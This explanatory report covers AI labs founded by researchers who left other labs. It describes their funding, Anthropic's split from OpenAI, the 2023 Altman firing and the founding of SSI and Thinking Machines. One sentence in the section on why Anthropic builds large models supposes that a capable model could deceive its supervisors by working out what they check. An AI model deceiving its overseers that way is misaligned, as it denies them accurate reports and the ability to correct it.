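# Frontier AI Labs Founded by Researchers Who Left Other Labs

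## Which AI labs were founded by people leaving other labs?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a larger one, that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of the companies that train such models, or hope to, were founded by researchers who left an older lab. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Such departures became common in 2025 and 2026, and investors sometimes committed more than a billion dollars before the new company had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015, then left OpenAI in 2024 and started another company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

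Here, a "spinout" is a new company whose founders left an existing AI lab (the "parent lab"), whether or not that lab agreed or invested. This is broader than the common business sense of a company that its parent sets up and partly owns. Relations between spinouts and their parent labs vary widely. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Google's owner, Alphabet, among the investors in Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other Google researchers founded in August 2026. Most spinouts have not reached the frontier, and those trying to are "aspiring frontier labs".

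### What leaves with the researchers and what stays behind

A frontier lab needs skilled researchers, training data, enough capital to lose money for years, and compute, the computing power for training and running models. Compute usually comes from specialised chips that the lab rents or buys. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, training a single frontier-sized model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars by November 2025, and the figure was heading towards $1 billion.

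Know-how is the easiest of these to move. Published papers explain the general design of a language model, but they leave out much of what makes a large training run succeed, such as how to filter and mix the data, which promising ideas failed at scale, and how to keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. A few people who have managed several such runs can do it again elsewhere. Their contracts usually forbid them to take code, files or trained models, but they still remember which experiments worked. California, where many of these labs are based, also does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from starting a competitor.

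Dean writes that within days of Discovery Loop's launch, the team had built its own file system, system for tracking code changes, and scheduler for sharing out work among machines. This is the company's own account, but it is believable because Dean and a fellow founder, Sanjay Ghemawat, had designed well-known systems of the same kind at Google.

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its chips. SSI spent its first two years on research, and in July 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that would raise its compute tenfold. In the announcement, Sutskever says that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer will let it do so (NVIDIA, 2026). Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture capital firm that specialises in AI, estimates that compute typically accounts for well over half of a new lab's spending. It argues that guaranteed access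 to chips over several years has become harder to get than money.

Some founders rent computing power from the company they left. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, and that Ineffable now has a computing partnership with Google Cloud.

Data falls in between. Anyone with enough money can collect text from the public web, but the parent lab keeps its licensed archives and its records of how people use its products. Open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run, have made this gap easier to close because a new lab can use them to generate training material. Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, did this for its first model, Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first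 AI model* (2026), the final phase of training drew on data from existing open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Inkling is also open-weight, so a business can train it further on its own data and keep it on its own machines.

### How a new lab sells shares

Because the founders start without chips, they need a great deal of money early, which they raise by selling part of the company. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The post-money valuation is the company's value implied by the sale, including the money just invested. The investors' share of the company is their investment divided by the post-money valuation.

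Suppose four founders each own 2 million shares, a quarter of the company. In the seed round, investors put in $200 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, so they receive 20%. The company issues them 2 million new shares at $100 each, which brings the total to 10 million. Each founder still has 2 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 25% to 20%, which is called dilution. If the company later raises $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5 billion, it gives up another 20%, and each founder drops to 16%. That stake is worth $800 million on paper, up from $200 million after the seed round. Founders accept dilution because a smaller stake can be worth more, although they get nothing from the increase if the company fails before they can sell.

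News reports often leave out whether a valuation includes the new money. Kahn reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. The investors received 22% of the company if the $5 billion includes their investment, or 18% if it doesn't. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* does specify, reporting that the company was discussing an investment of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money.

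Anthropic and Discovery Loop also chose an unusual legal form, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The law lets the directors decide how much weight the purpose gets.

### The family tree

The table covers fourteen of the best-known spinouts in order of founding.

| Company | Year | Founders | Parent lab | Status in December 2026 |
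|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang, Nick Frosst | Google | Sells AI models to businesses |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | OpenAI | Frontier lab; went public in November 2026 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | Google | Google rehired the founders in 2024; company in bankruptcy, sale of its platform awaiting court approval |
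| Inflection | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan, Reid Hoffman | DeepMind | Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff in 2024; the remaining company turned to business customers |
| Adept | 2022 | David Luan, Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar | Google; Luan earlier at OpenAI | Amazon hired Luan and much of the team in 2024 and licensed the technology |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | DeepMind, Meta | Independent; known for open-weight models |
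| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and others | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy, Daniel Gross | OpenAI; Gross earlier at Apple | Aspiring frontier lab under Sutskever and Levy; no model released by mid-November |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mira Murati and others | OpenAI | Released its first model in July 2026 |
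| AMI Labs | 2025 | Yann LeCun and others | Meta | Aspiring frontier lab; has raised over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | David Silver | Google DeepMind | Aspiring frontier lab; raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 |
| Recursive Superintelligence | 2025 | Richard Socher, Tim Rocktäschel and others | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Aspiring frontier lab |
| Mirendil | 2026 | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta | Anthropic | Early-stage company working on AI for science |
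| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | Aspiring frontier lab; raised $1.2 billion; 43 staff |

The founding years and founders' names are less certain than they appear. Kahn found in British company records that a Canadian entrepreneur, Geordie Rose, set up Ineffable in November 2025, and that Silver became a director only in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. The company does not count Rose as a founder, but in September 2026 it gave the title of "cofounder" to six new recruits, four of them from DeepMind. xAI is also only loosely a spinout. Musk helped found OpenAI but left its board in 2018, five years before starting xAI, so the company's link to other labs is mainly through the researchers he recruited.

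### Three waves

Cohere came early. The other thirteen companies fall into three waves, which differ in what investors had reason to believe at the time.

Anthropic, Character.AI, Inflection and Adept all started in 2021 or 2022, before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot. They also worked with far smaller sums. Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT. Of the four companies, only Anthropic has stayed independent under its founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, dates its stock-market listing to 19 November 2026. The other three lost their leaders to Google, Microsoft and Amazon within a few months of one another in 2024.

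Mistral, xAI and SSI were founded in 2023 and 2024. By then demand was no longer in doubt, but the cost of entry had risen, and the largest cloud companies had already chosen partners, with Microsoft backing OpenAI and Amazon backing Anthropic. SSI changed investors' expectations the most. Sutskever launched it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). According to Radical Ventures, SSI raised $1 billion within four months, investors valued it at $32 billion less than a year later, and the surge in funding for new labs began with it. Up to early 2024, venture investors had put less than $1 billion a quarter into all model developers outside the frontier labs.

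In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people, and cited an investor's prediction that a model would appear within days. But by 14 November SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service that put the chance of any release before the new year at 5%.

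The wave of 2025 and 2026 is the largest. It began with Thinking Machines. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced the company in 2025, when it raised a record $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation. Many who have left since then held very senior posts. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Dean was Google's chief scientist (BNN Bloomberg, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion*, 2026).

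The new companies also tend to focus on a particular technical approach. AMI Labs works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, whereas language models predict the next piece of text. Silver's company relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

Google DeepMind has produced more of these founders than any other lab. Radical Ventures counts over 40 people who have left it to found AI companies, more than from the other three labs it classes as frontier labs combined. In September 2026, Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported that one such group was negotiating its first large investment. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, reported that Thore Graepel, one of the creators of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, had opened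 a lab in London. Both of Mirendil's founders worked at Anthropic, which itself began as a spinout.

### How many neolabs there are

Journalists and investors call most companies of the latest wave "neolabs", meaning research-led AI companies, most of them founded since 2024, that raise large sums before they have a product. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which together have raised more than $40 billion. That is about a tenth of the nearly $400 billion it estimates the frontier labs have raised.

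Radical Ventures benefits if other investors see neolabs as a large and growing category. It has invested in Cohere, World Labs, Periodic Labs and a dozen other model developers, it co-led Discovery Loop's seed round, and its survey ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. The largest sums are fairly certain because news organisations have reported the billion-dollar rounds individually. It is less clear which companies count as neolabs. Kahn, for instance, includes Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023.

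Not all of the 40 neolabs are spinouts. Some neolab founders came straight from doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford and Oxford and had never worked at an AI company. Many neolabs also don't aim to become frontier labs. Radical Ventures attributes only $15 billion to neolabs that pursue general intelligence, which suggests that more than half of the $40 billion went to companies with narrower aims. The money is also very unevenly spread, as SSI's $7 billion to $8 billion alone would be nearly a fifth of the total.

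## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told its staff that he and six colleagues were leaving to start a new organisation, which became Anthropic. The usual explanation, that they left over safety, is broadly right but incomplete. Amodei and his allies thought AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to make the important decisions about it. They had also fought those leaders for years over authority and credit.

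### The seven founders

Anthropic counts seven founders, but some accounts list eight. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, refers to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and "our five other co-founders". Inter Capital, an investment blog, names the same seven people as the table below. The eighth is Ben Mann, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and left at about the same time. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026), for example, calls him a co-founder.

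| Founder | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy; earlier co-led the language-model project |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor who led research on scaling laws with McCandlish |
| Sam McCandlish | Led research on scaling laws with Kaplan |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
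| Chris Olah | Led research on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |

The group had done much of the work that made OpenAI the leader in language models. Five of the seven co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model. Four of them, including Kaplan and McCandlish, had written *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with other OpenAI researchers earlier that year.

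Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the model grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues found that loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, as long as training data and compute are not limiting factors. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts its loss by about 16%. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower. The trend held over several orders of magnitude, which suggested that a developer with enough money could build a better model just by making it bigger.

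Amodei had believed something like this since at least 2017, when he wrote a 26-page internal essay on the "Big Blob of Compute". Kevin Roose describes the essay in a September 2026 article for The Atlantic, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. If progress depended mainly on scale, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might arrive soon. It would then matter a great deal who ran the company that built it.

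### Three years of disputes

Most of what is publicly known about the quarrel comes from Roose's article and a March 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Roose interviewed more than 150 people, and the Journal spoke to current and former employees of both companies. Many of these sources had worked for one side or the other, and most were recalling events from at least five years earlier.

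According to the Journal, Amodei's unhappiness began in 2017, the year after he joined OpenAI from Google. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, to list what each employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 employees, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel.

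Later that year Brockman proposed raising money by selling AGI to governments. The Journal reports that he meant the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and that Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason. In Roose's account, Brockman and Sutskever planned an auction and reasoned that governments would eventually take the technology anyway. Amodei objected by email in December 2017 that the plan would intensify an arms race and might contribute to human rights atrocities.

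OpenAI disputes part of this story. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, says OpenAI's leaders first imagined a coalition of countries that would develop AGI together and share its benefits, and only later discussed having countries compete to pay for priority access. This sequence could explain how both sides believe their own version.

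When Musk left in early 2018, Sam Altman took over. According to the Journal investigation in To Vima, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman agreed, but he had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if he did a bad job. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but when Amodei learned of the second, he felt Altman had misled him.

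The next fight was about who could work on language models. Brockman wanted to join the project, and both Amodeis refused. When Altman pressed them to find a role for Brockman, Daniela Amodei offered to step down rather than accept him, and Altman gave way.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 caused a more serious dispute. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The most practical way to keep this promise would have been to let the other project acquire OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no power to block an acquisition. Altman reported that Microsoft had refused. Roose writes that Amodei did not believe him, and suspected that Altman had conceded the point to close the deal or had never raised it.

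Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an investigation by The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's team worried that the model might reach AGI. This worry was one reason the Microsoft deal was delayed for months. The team was badly wrong about GPT-3, but there is good evidence that it was sincere, because it acted on the worry even though this delayed its employer's funding.

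The same investigation describes Amodei's unusual secrecy. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. While OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research, he pushed for reviews of whether publishing a result could be dangerous. He also closed many of his team's code repositories and chat channels to the rest of the company. These measures were consistent with a fear of AI misuse, but they also made his team a faction. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei used safety as a shortcut to winning any argument, which infuriated people on other teams.

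By 2020 the executives could barely work together. The Journal describes a meeting at which Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. In March Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she answered him point by point.

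By then, Amodei was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. During private testing of GPT-3, for instance, he asked for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a second, longer list. The Generative AI Newsletter reports that a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman drew on years of Amodei's private notes. Notes made at the time are better evidence than memories, but Amodei was a party to the dispute and was building a case.

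### How they left

Roose traces the plan to leave to 2019. Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, and Kaplan suggested that the people who cared most about safety start a company together instead. By the time Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying at OpenAI, in 2020, the seven founders had come together.

The accounts of those conditions differ. Roose reports that Amodei wanted the safety team to have a veto over new products, expected Altman to refuse, and hoped the demand would force a compromise. In the Journal's account, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Sutskever gave a similar account in October 2025, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither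 accepting nor rejecting this. Sutskever was hardly neutral, since as OpenAI's chief scientist he would have lost authority himself.

During the talks, the seven planned their company in a private chat channel named "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". 量子位 reports that they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. They then hired lawyers to settle the terms of what people involved called "the Divorce".

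Under the deal Roose describes, the founders had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff, after which neither side would poach from the other for a year. The founders could take some internal research documents. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other in public.

Amodei announced the departures at an all-staff video meeting in December. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and OpenAI then removed all seven from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops remotely. The founders had no computers, chips or data of their own when they held their first video call a few hours later. They considered the name Sparrow Systems before choosing Anthropic. Others soon followed, and the Journal counts nearly a dozen employees who left with the Amodeis.

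The founders incorporated Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, in January 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. According to Roose, Amodei's founding plan described a safety research lab of about 50 people and put the cost of building AGI at about $10 billion. Even the first plan therefore implied outside investment on a scale that no safety research group had ever needed.

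### What they said at the time and what they said later

The only detailed public statement from the time is a blog post that OpenAI (2020) published on 29 December. It does not mention a dispute. OpenAI thanked Amodei for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and reported that his new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished the group well. At a staff meeting, Amodei thanked Altman and said they shared the goal of safe AGI.

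Because the two sides had promised not to disparage each other, these compliments are nearly worthless as evidence of how they felt. The remark about products and research is more useful because it matches a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks. According to the Journal investigation in To Vima, he distinguished "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which study and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Mira Murati would oversee research, product and partnerships to integrate them more closely, while the departing group wanted more distance between research and products.

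The founders were also restrained in early interviews. In March 2022 the Amodeis said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that they had wanted to make a focused research bet with a small group of people who shared their views.

Amodei was more direct in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left because of the Microsoft deal. He also denied that they had objected to commercialisation, saying he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision with trusted colleagues than to argue with someone else's.

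In July 2025 he went further on the Big Technology podcast, in an interview that Fortune (2025) called candid and emotionally charged. According to The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the work on GPT-3, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. Business Today (2026) reports that he similarly told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he saw no use in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

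Amodei had a commercial reason to say this by then. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the same customers, and the Journal reports that Anthropic's staff privately said their brand strategy was to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The same caution applies to the OpenAI employees who described the Amodeis to Roose as power-hungry and hypocritical. Statements from either company after about 2023 partly reflect this commercial competition.

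### How well each explanation holds up

Concern about safety is the explanation best supported by evidence from before the split. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and Olah wrote with others, appeared in June 2016, when both were at Google and neither had any quarrel with Altman. The 2017 email about an arms race, the alarm about GPT-3 and the 2020 memo came later, but still before Anthropic existed. Only the paper was public at the time, and the rest are known through journalists.

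Distrust of OpenAI's leadership is also a well-supported reason. Both major investigations describe it, citing different incidents, and it fits what Amodei has said since 2024. It would also have made the worry about safety more acute. Researchers who expect AGI within a few years, and think it could kill people on a vast scale, will find it harder to work for someone they don't trust to decide when to release it. Z Finance's translation describes Amodei's lasting fear that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI.

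The evidence is mixed on whether commercialisation and the Microsoft deal contributed to the departure. Roose reports that Amodei resented OpenAI's commercial turn, but Amodei denies that he left because of it. His memo helps reconcile the two accounts, because a company that is 25% market still sells products. He seems to have accepted that a lab needs revenue but objected to how much commercial aims shaped OpenAI and to particular terms of the Microsoft deal. His denial is believable if it means that he did not oppose selling AI, but less so if it means that the Microsoft deal had no part in the break, since the argument over the acquisition clause was one of his main reasons for distrusting Altman.

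The founders also wanted to run a scaling programme themselves. They had discovered the scaling laws and built GPT-3, and their private plans covered chips and researchers from the start. This ambition is compatible with their other motives, including their disagreements with OpenAI.

Personal ambition mattered too. The Journal reports that Amodei felt OpenAI gave him too little credit, and that he was angry in 2018 to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. In November 2019 he won a promotion, and Altman assured the board by email that Amodei would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. None of this had much to do with safety, but his final conditions are harder to classify, because a safety veto would have reduced the risk of a reckless release while also giving his own team power over everyone else's products.

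These sources are mostly about the Amodeis and say much less about why Brown, McCandlish, Olah and the others left OpenAI, then the leading language-model lab. Most of them were not involved in the executives' quarrels, so disputes over Brockman's role or Amodei's publicity are unlikely to explain their decisions. A shared view of safety and a wish to keep working together are more plausible reasons. In 2019, Kaplan had proposed a company of people who already agreed about safety.

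### Why they then built large models themselves

The founders argue that good safety research requires the most capable models. This is their reason for training more powerful AI, which can seem inconsistent with leaving a lab over the dangers of AI. Anthropic's fullest early statement of this argument is *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023.

The argument begins with the scaling laws. If larger models are predictably better, some company will build them whether or not safety researchers take part. Some of the worst dangers may also appear only in very capable models. For example, a model cannot deceive its supervisors in sophisticated ways until it can work out what they know and what they will check. Researchers with only small models could not study such dangers until another company had already built the dangerous system.

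Many safety techniques also work only with a capable model. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a weak model's criticisms are not good enough to learn from. Other techniques may work on small models but fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them again as models grow. If large models turn out to be too dangerous to build, governments will want proof, which probably has to come from experiments on large models.

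This argument explains why the founders wanted to build large models but not why they left, since OpenAI already had the largest one and they were in charge of it. They also had to believe that OpenAI's leaders would not give safety research enough priority or act on its findings. Because they distrusted Altman and Brockman, their concern about safety led them to start a competitor.

Critics can agree that safety research needs large models but doubt that it needs the largest ones. A model a year behind the frontier may show most of the same problems, and outside researchers can now study capable open-weight models at little cost. This objection was weaker in 2021, when no open-weight model came close to GPT-3 in size. The founders could also reply that a lab that always studies year-old models will discover new dangers too late.

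A bigger difficulty is that training frontier models costs so much that a lab must attract investors and sell products, which exposes it to the commercial pressure Amodei had complained about at OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with that pressure. A new frontier lab may also push its rivals to move faster.

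A lab can also use this argument to justify building each new model, however risky, because each may have new dangers to study, unless the lab decides in advance what would make it stop. Daniela Amodei has acknowledged a related worry, telling Roose that Anthropic's founders ask themselves whether they might accidentally make things worse and whether they understand safety as well as they think they do.

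## Why did Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati leave OpenAI, and what did they build?

Nearly three years after Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had pushed for the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then helped bring him back. Both left in 2024. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which works in secret on a single very powerful system. Murati founded Thinking Machines, which sells tools for customising AI models and publishes models of its own.

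### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a fast-growing company. A majority of the directors could remove any other director without warning. After three resignations earlier in 2023, six directors remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. With Sutskever on their side, they had four of the six votes.

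OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, telling him by video call minutes before the public announcement. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned that day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return.

Murati soon decided to rehire both men. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered him a research team. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Altman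 returned that week under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

During the weekend of the crisis, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded after the earlier split. The merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies, but the talks failed. Sutskever later testified that he had been very unhappy about the idea.

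### What the testimony added

For two years the public knew little about why the board had acted. Much of what has emerged since comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sutskever and Murati testified.

Sutskever said in October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had compiled a dossier of internal messages and documents, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The New Yorker later described it as about 70 pages long. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted he had believed some of her accounts without checking them with the other people involved.

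Murati's testimony supports at least part of the dossier. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

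But Murati then worked to reinstate Altman. She explained why at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) summarises in Chinese. She said she had realised that the board's decision could destroy the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Toner was more critical, testifying that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing, without realising that she was the wind.

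These accounts are compatible, since Murati could have distrusted Altman and given the board her evidence, yet still thought it was a mistake to fire him with no plan for the following week. The employees' letter makes her fear of a collapse believable, although by 2026 she was running a competitor and had reason to present herself as the person who had restored order.

Nobody has settled whether the board was right. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it published no report. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so we can't infer from the verdict whether Altman misled his colleagues.

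The role of safety is also disputed. Globes describes the quarrel as ideological, with Sutskever wanting to limit the models and Altman wanting a profitable company. But Shear said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner's later explanation helps connect these accounts. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. Anthropic's founders had made a similar complaint.

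### Two polite departures

Neither Sutskever nor Murati criticised OpenAI when they announced their departures. On 14 May 2024, Sutskever called the company's progress miraculous, said he was confident it would build safe AGI under Altman's leadership, and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. Murati said on 25 September that she was leaving because she wanted time and space for her own exploration.

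Sutskever's praise is hard to reconcile with a dossier accusing Altman of lying, but departing staff had a financial reason to be polite. In the same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to disparage it. OpenAI had abandoned this practice by the time Murati left, so it explains less about her silence.

The events before Sutskever's departure are better evidence of his reasons. Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, a month before the board fired Altman. Afterwards Sutskever lost his board seat, and he had little prospect of influencing a company run by the man he had tried to remove. He also led a team that studied how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it days after he left. Concern about safety, distrust and loss of position all gave him reason to leave, and there is no good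 way to tell how much each mattered.

The case that the crisis drove Murati out is weaker. She distrusted Altman on at least one important matter, but she helped to restore him and stayed another ten months. She may simply have wanted to run her own company. Her sworn testimony explains why she might have been unhappy at OpenAI, but not why she left when she did.

### SSI's plan to skip the products

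Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work. Other labs release a series of models, using the revenue from each to help pay for the next and improving their safety methods along the way.

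The argument for this plan is that it frees SSI from commercial pressure. A company with customers has to meet release dates, respond to competitors and assign researchers to improving products, as Sutskever had seen at OpenAI. Without products, SSI could in principle delay a dangerous system for as long as necessary. It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, which would let it "scale in peace".

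The plan also has drawbacks. A lab without products has no revenue, so it depends on investors, who can become impatient. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. The lab also has no ordinary users to find faults that its researchers would miss. And if the first release is a superintelligence, a mistake in its safety measures could be far more serious than a mistake in a chatbot.

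### From scaling to research, and back to scaling

Sutskever gave his fullest account of SSI's technical bet in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his view that researchers made progress mainly by trying new ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mainly by scaling up data, models and compute from 2020 to 2025. Sutskever thought that scaling would still bring improvements, but probably not another leap like those of the previous decade, so he believed the field was returning to an age of research.

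One reason is that scaling has diminishing returns, as the scaling laws imply, and another is that the supply of good text is limited. Sutskever's main reason, though, was that current models generalise much worse than people do. They can do very well on difficult tests but fail at simple practical work, for example by reintroducing one bug while fixing another. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. A second student, who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well, would probably have the better career, and more practice would not make the first student like the second.

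If this is right, a small lab has a chance, because testing a new idea takes much less compute than training the largest models, and the big labs use much of their compute to serve customers. Sutskever's argument is worth taking seriously because he did as much as anyone to establish scaling. But it also helps his company, which has fewer chips than its rivals and needs investors to believe that chips are not decisive. The larger labs' models have continued to improve quickly since he made it. That makes the need for a new approach look less urgent, but it does not refute him, because he had not predicted that they would stop improving.

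In the same interview he softened the straight-shot plan. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. He also now described superintelligence as something like a very able teenager who knows little at first but can learn any job. Such a system would have to be out in the world to become useful.

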